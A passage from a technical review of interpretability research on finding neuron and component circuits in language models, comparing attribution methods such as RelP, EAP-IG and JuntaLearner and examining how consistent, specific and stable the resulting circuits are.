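| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
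| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with averages and measured the right verb's lead over the wrong one.

They compared integrated gradients with RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as multiplications by constants, whose values are set by the current input. It then multiplies the gradient of this simplified model by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts. For gated neurons, which multiply two factors, RelP also halves the gradient so that the credit adds up to the activation. If the factors are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but without halving, multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results would give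 12.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP. The RelP circuits were about as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position where it is in the circuit. In the "secretaries" task, for example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at the subject, at "near" and at the last word. The circuit also relies on attention, which keeps running throughout the test.

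The connections between neurons are much less sparse. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only selected connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

For most skills, there is no matching prompt that differs only in the skill. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the original prompts. They measured each activation from zero instead of from its value on a changed prompt, so the RelP score became the activation times its gradient. Feed-forward neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the other units of the original model, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the final test replaced activations with averages or with zero.

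These results are encouraging for skill neurons, but the task was still unusually controlled. The sentences came from templates, and the score used a known wrong verb for comparison. A spatial reasoning question may have many wrong answers, none of which is the natural one to compare against.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues did not use a wrong answer for comparison. Instead, they attributed the sum of the five highest output scores to neurons for 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. This is weaker evidence than the agreement tests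 because people chose the neurons and one scaling factor for each group. In a more systematic test, the researchers scaled one "say a capital" neuron across all 50 questions. For most of them, at least one scaling factor changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could pass these tests and still differ from one example to the next, or matter equally for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, picking out a recipient, colour questions, easy science questions and hard science questions.

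For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of units by EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. They did this once for components (attention heads and feed-forward modules) and once for neurons, and calculated three measures:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy after zeroing random units of the same kinds and number, minus the accuracy after zeroing the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy.
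- The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward modules. Neuron circuits are much more specific, and their necessity was generally higher. When the task was picking out a recipient, however, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

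The specificity gap for neurons is good evidence that sets of neurons can matter for particular tasks. Answer format alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the colour and science questions are both multiple choice, yet their neuron circuits hardly overlapped. But the circuits differ in size, and a task with a larger circuit may have a larger gap for that reason alone.

The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the top 10% is almost 23,000, and most of them probably have tiny effects and unstable ranks. The 3.9% that recur across examples still amount to about 900 neurons, more than the 200 that were enough for verb agreement. The size of the set doesn't fully explain the low reuse, though, because reuse was much lower for neurons than for components even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

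The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average.

### Circuits that change with the input

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits imply different computations. It uses a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a control sample that followed natural frequencies. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, each time on newly generated sequences, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

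Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. To test whether this reflected specialisation, the researchers added the connections found in only one condition to a core of connections found in all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the connections' own band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred.

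A small advantage on a circuit's own band remained in all five models, but it disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead of activations from other prompts. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, none of the benefit transferred between rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. In a smaller experiment on verb agreement in the Pythia models, transfer between frequency bands was again broad.

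The result also depends on whether the test keeps selected components or selected connections. Suppose a circuit contains one connection from each of ten components, and each component has ten outgoing connections. Testing by connections keeps only the circuit's ten connections, while testing by components keeps all 100. For the core shared by all conditions, accuracy was higher when testing by components than by connections, by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A list of skill neurons doesn't specify connections, so the usual tests keep all of each neuron's connections to later layers. These tests can show that the neurons are sufficient with all their connections, but not which connections matter.

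### Connections, heads and ties

Two models can appear to share a circuit under one method of comparison but not under another. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks needed a single proof rule and five needed a combination of rules. Names and irrelevant premises varied at random, but the rules stayed fixed.

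The researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to a random baseline. The overlap between the top ten attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

For example, suppose two models each have 1,024 heads. In each model, three heads have high scores and the rest score zero, and the two models share none of their high-scoring heads. If the software fills the other seven places in each top-ten list in numerical order, both lists will usually contain the same seven unimportant heads, for a Jaccard overlap of 7/13 = 0.54. With random tie-breaking, the expected overlap is close to zero. Rankings by lasso weights carry the same risk, because most neurons have a weight of exactly zero.

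Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints and ranked them by the size of their smallest circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. In the sparse model, they also removed components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its separate rules. This reduced accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs. The result is evidence that these components have a specific role, though other components might also be able to fill it.

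### How the measure decides which method leads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a search method, JuntaLearner, that takes interactions into account. It replaces the activations of whole sets of attention heads, learns which heads tend to belong to sets with large effects, and gradually reduces the size of the sets. They compared it with other methods on five tasks in each of three models, using three measures:

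- Faithfulness is defined as before, with activations from a changed prompt as replacements.
- Kill is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit's activations are replaced, which equals 1 − completeness.
- Net is kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks.

They summarised each measure with a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages the measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, with no extra credit for values above 1. On this scale, the range from 1% to 2% of the heads counts as much as the range from 50% to 100%. The table gives the average CRS.

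| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka attribution nearly ties for first place on faithfulness but is well behind on kill and net. This fits how the methods learn. Matryoshka attribution trains by replacing everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by replacing the circuit, as the kill test does.

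Even the way of summarising faithfulness can change which method ranks first. On MIB's test set, Matryoshka attribution had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits outperformed the intact model. CMD penalises this, and JuntaLearner did far better on it. Over 12 combinations of model and task, its values of 1 − CMD added up to 9.1, against 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. CRS favoured Matryoshka attribution because its faithfulness rose earlier.

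Replacing one head at a time ignores interactions between heads, but it did almost as well as JuntaLearner, though only when the researchers ranked heads by signed effect, with the most helpful first. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect lowered the method's scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. Interactions can thus distort the scores of particular heads without ruining the overall ranking. These results may not carry over to feed-forward neurons, which are far more numerous and have much smaller individual effects.

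### Noise or equally valid descriptions

The finding that searches return different circuits can be interpreted in two ways. The search may be unstable, so that it selects many of the units or connections by chance. Or several circuits may describe the same mechanism equally well, just as A and B are equally good choices in the network with copies.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has evidence for both. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87% to 93% were found in just one of three runs, which suggests noise. Combining the runs by majority vote raised accuracy by about five points. But a circuit from one run kept 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another run's data. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three runs. The unstable connections can't all be useless, since adding them to the core improved accuracy, but the search could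 evidently have chosen others instead.

The evidence doesn't establish the stronger version of the second reading, that the model contains several complete, independent routes to the answer. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so the rest of the model could not do the task alone. The same was true of the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. A shared core with interchangeable additions fits the copying results better than separate routes do.

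For neurons, another possibility is that different examples of a task really use different neurons. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a fuzzy set that varies with the input. One could test this by using the neurons selected for one addition problem as the circuit for another. If they worked equally well, the differences in which neurons were selected would come from noise or from neurons that can substitute for one another. If they worked only on similar problems, "addition" would be too broad a label for what those neurons do.
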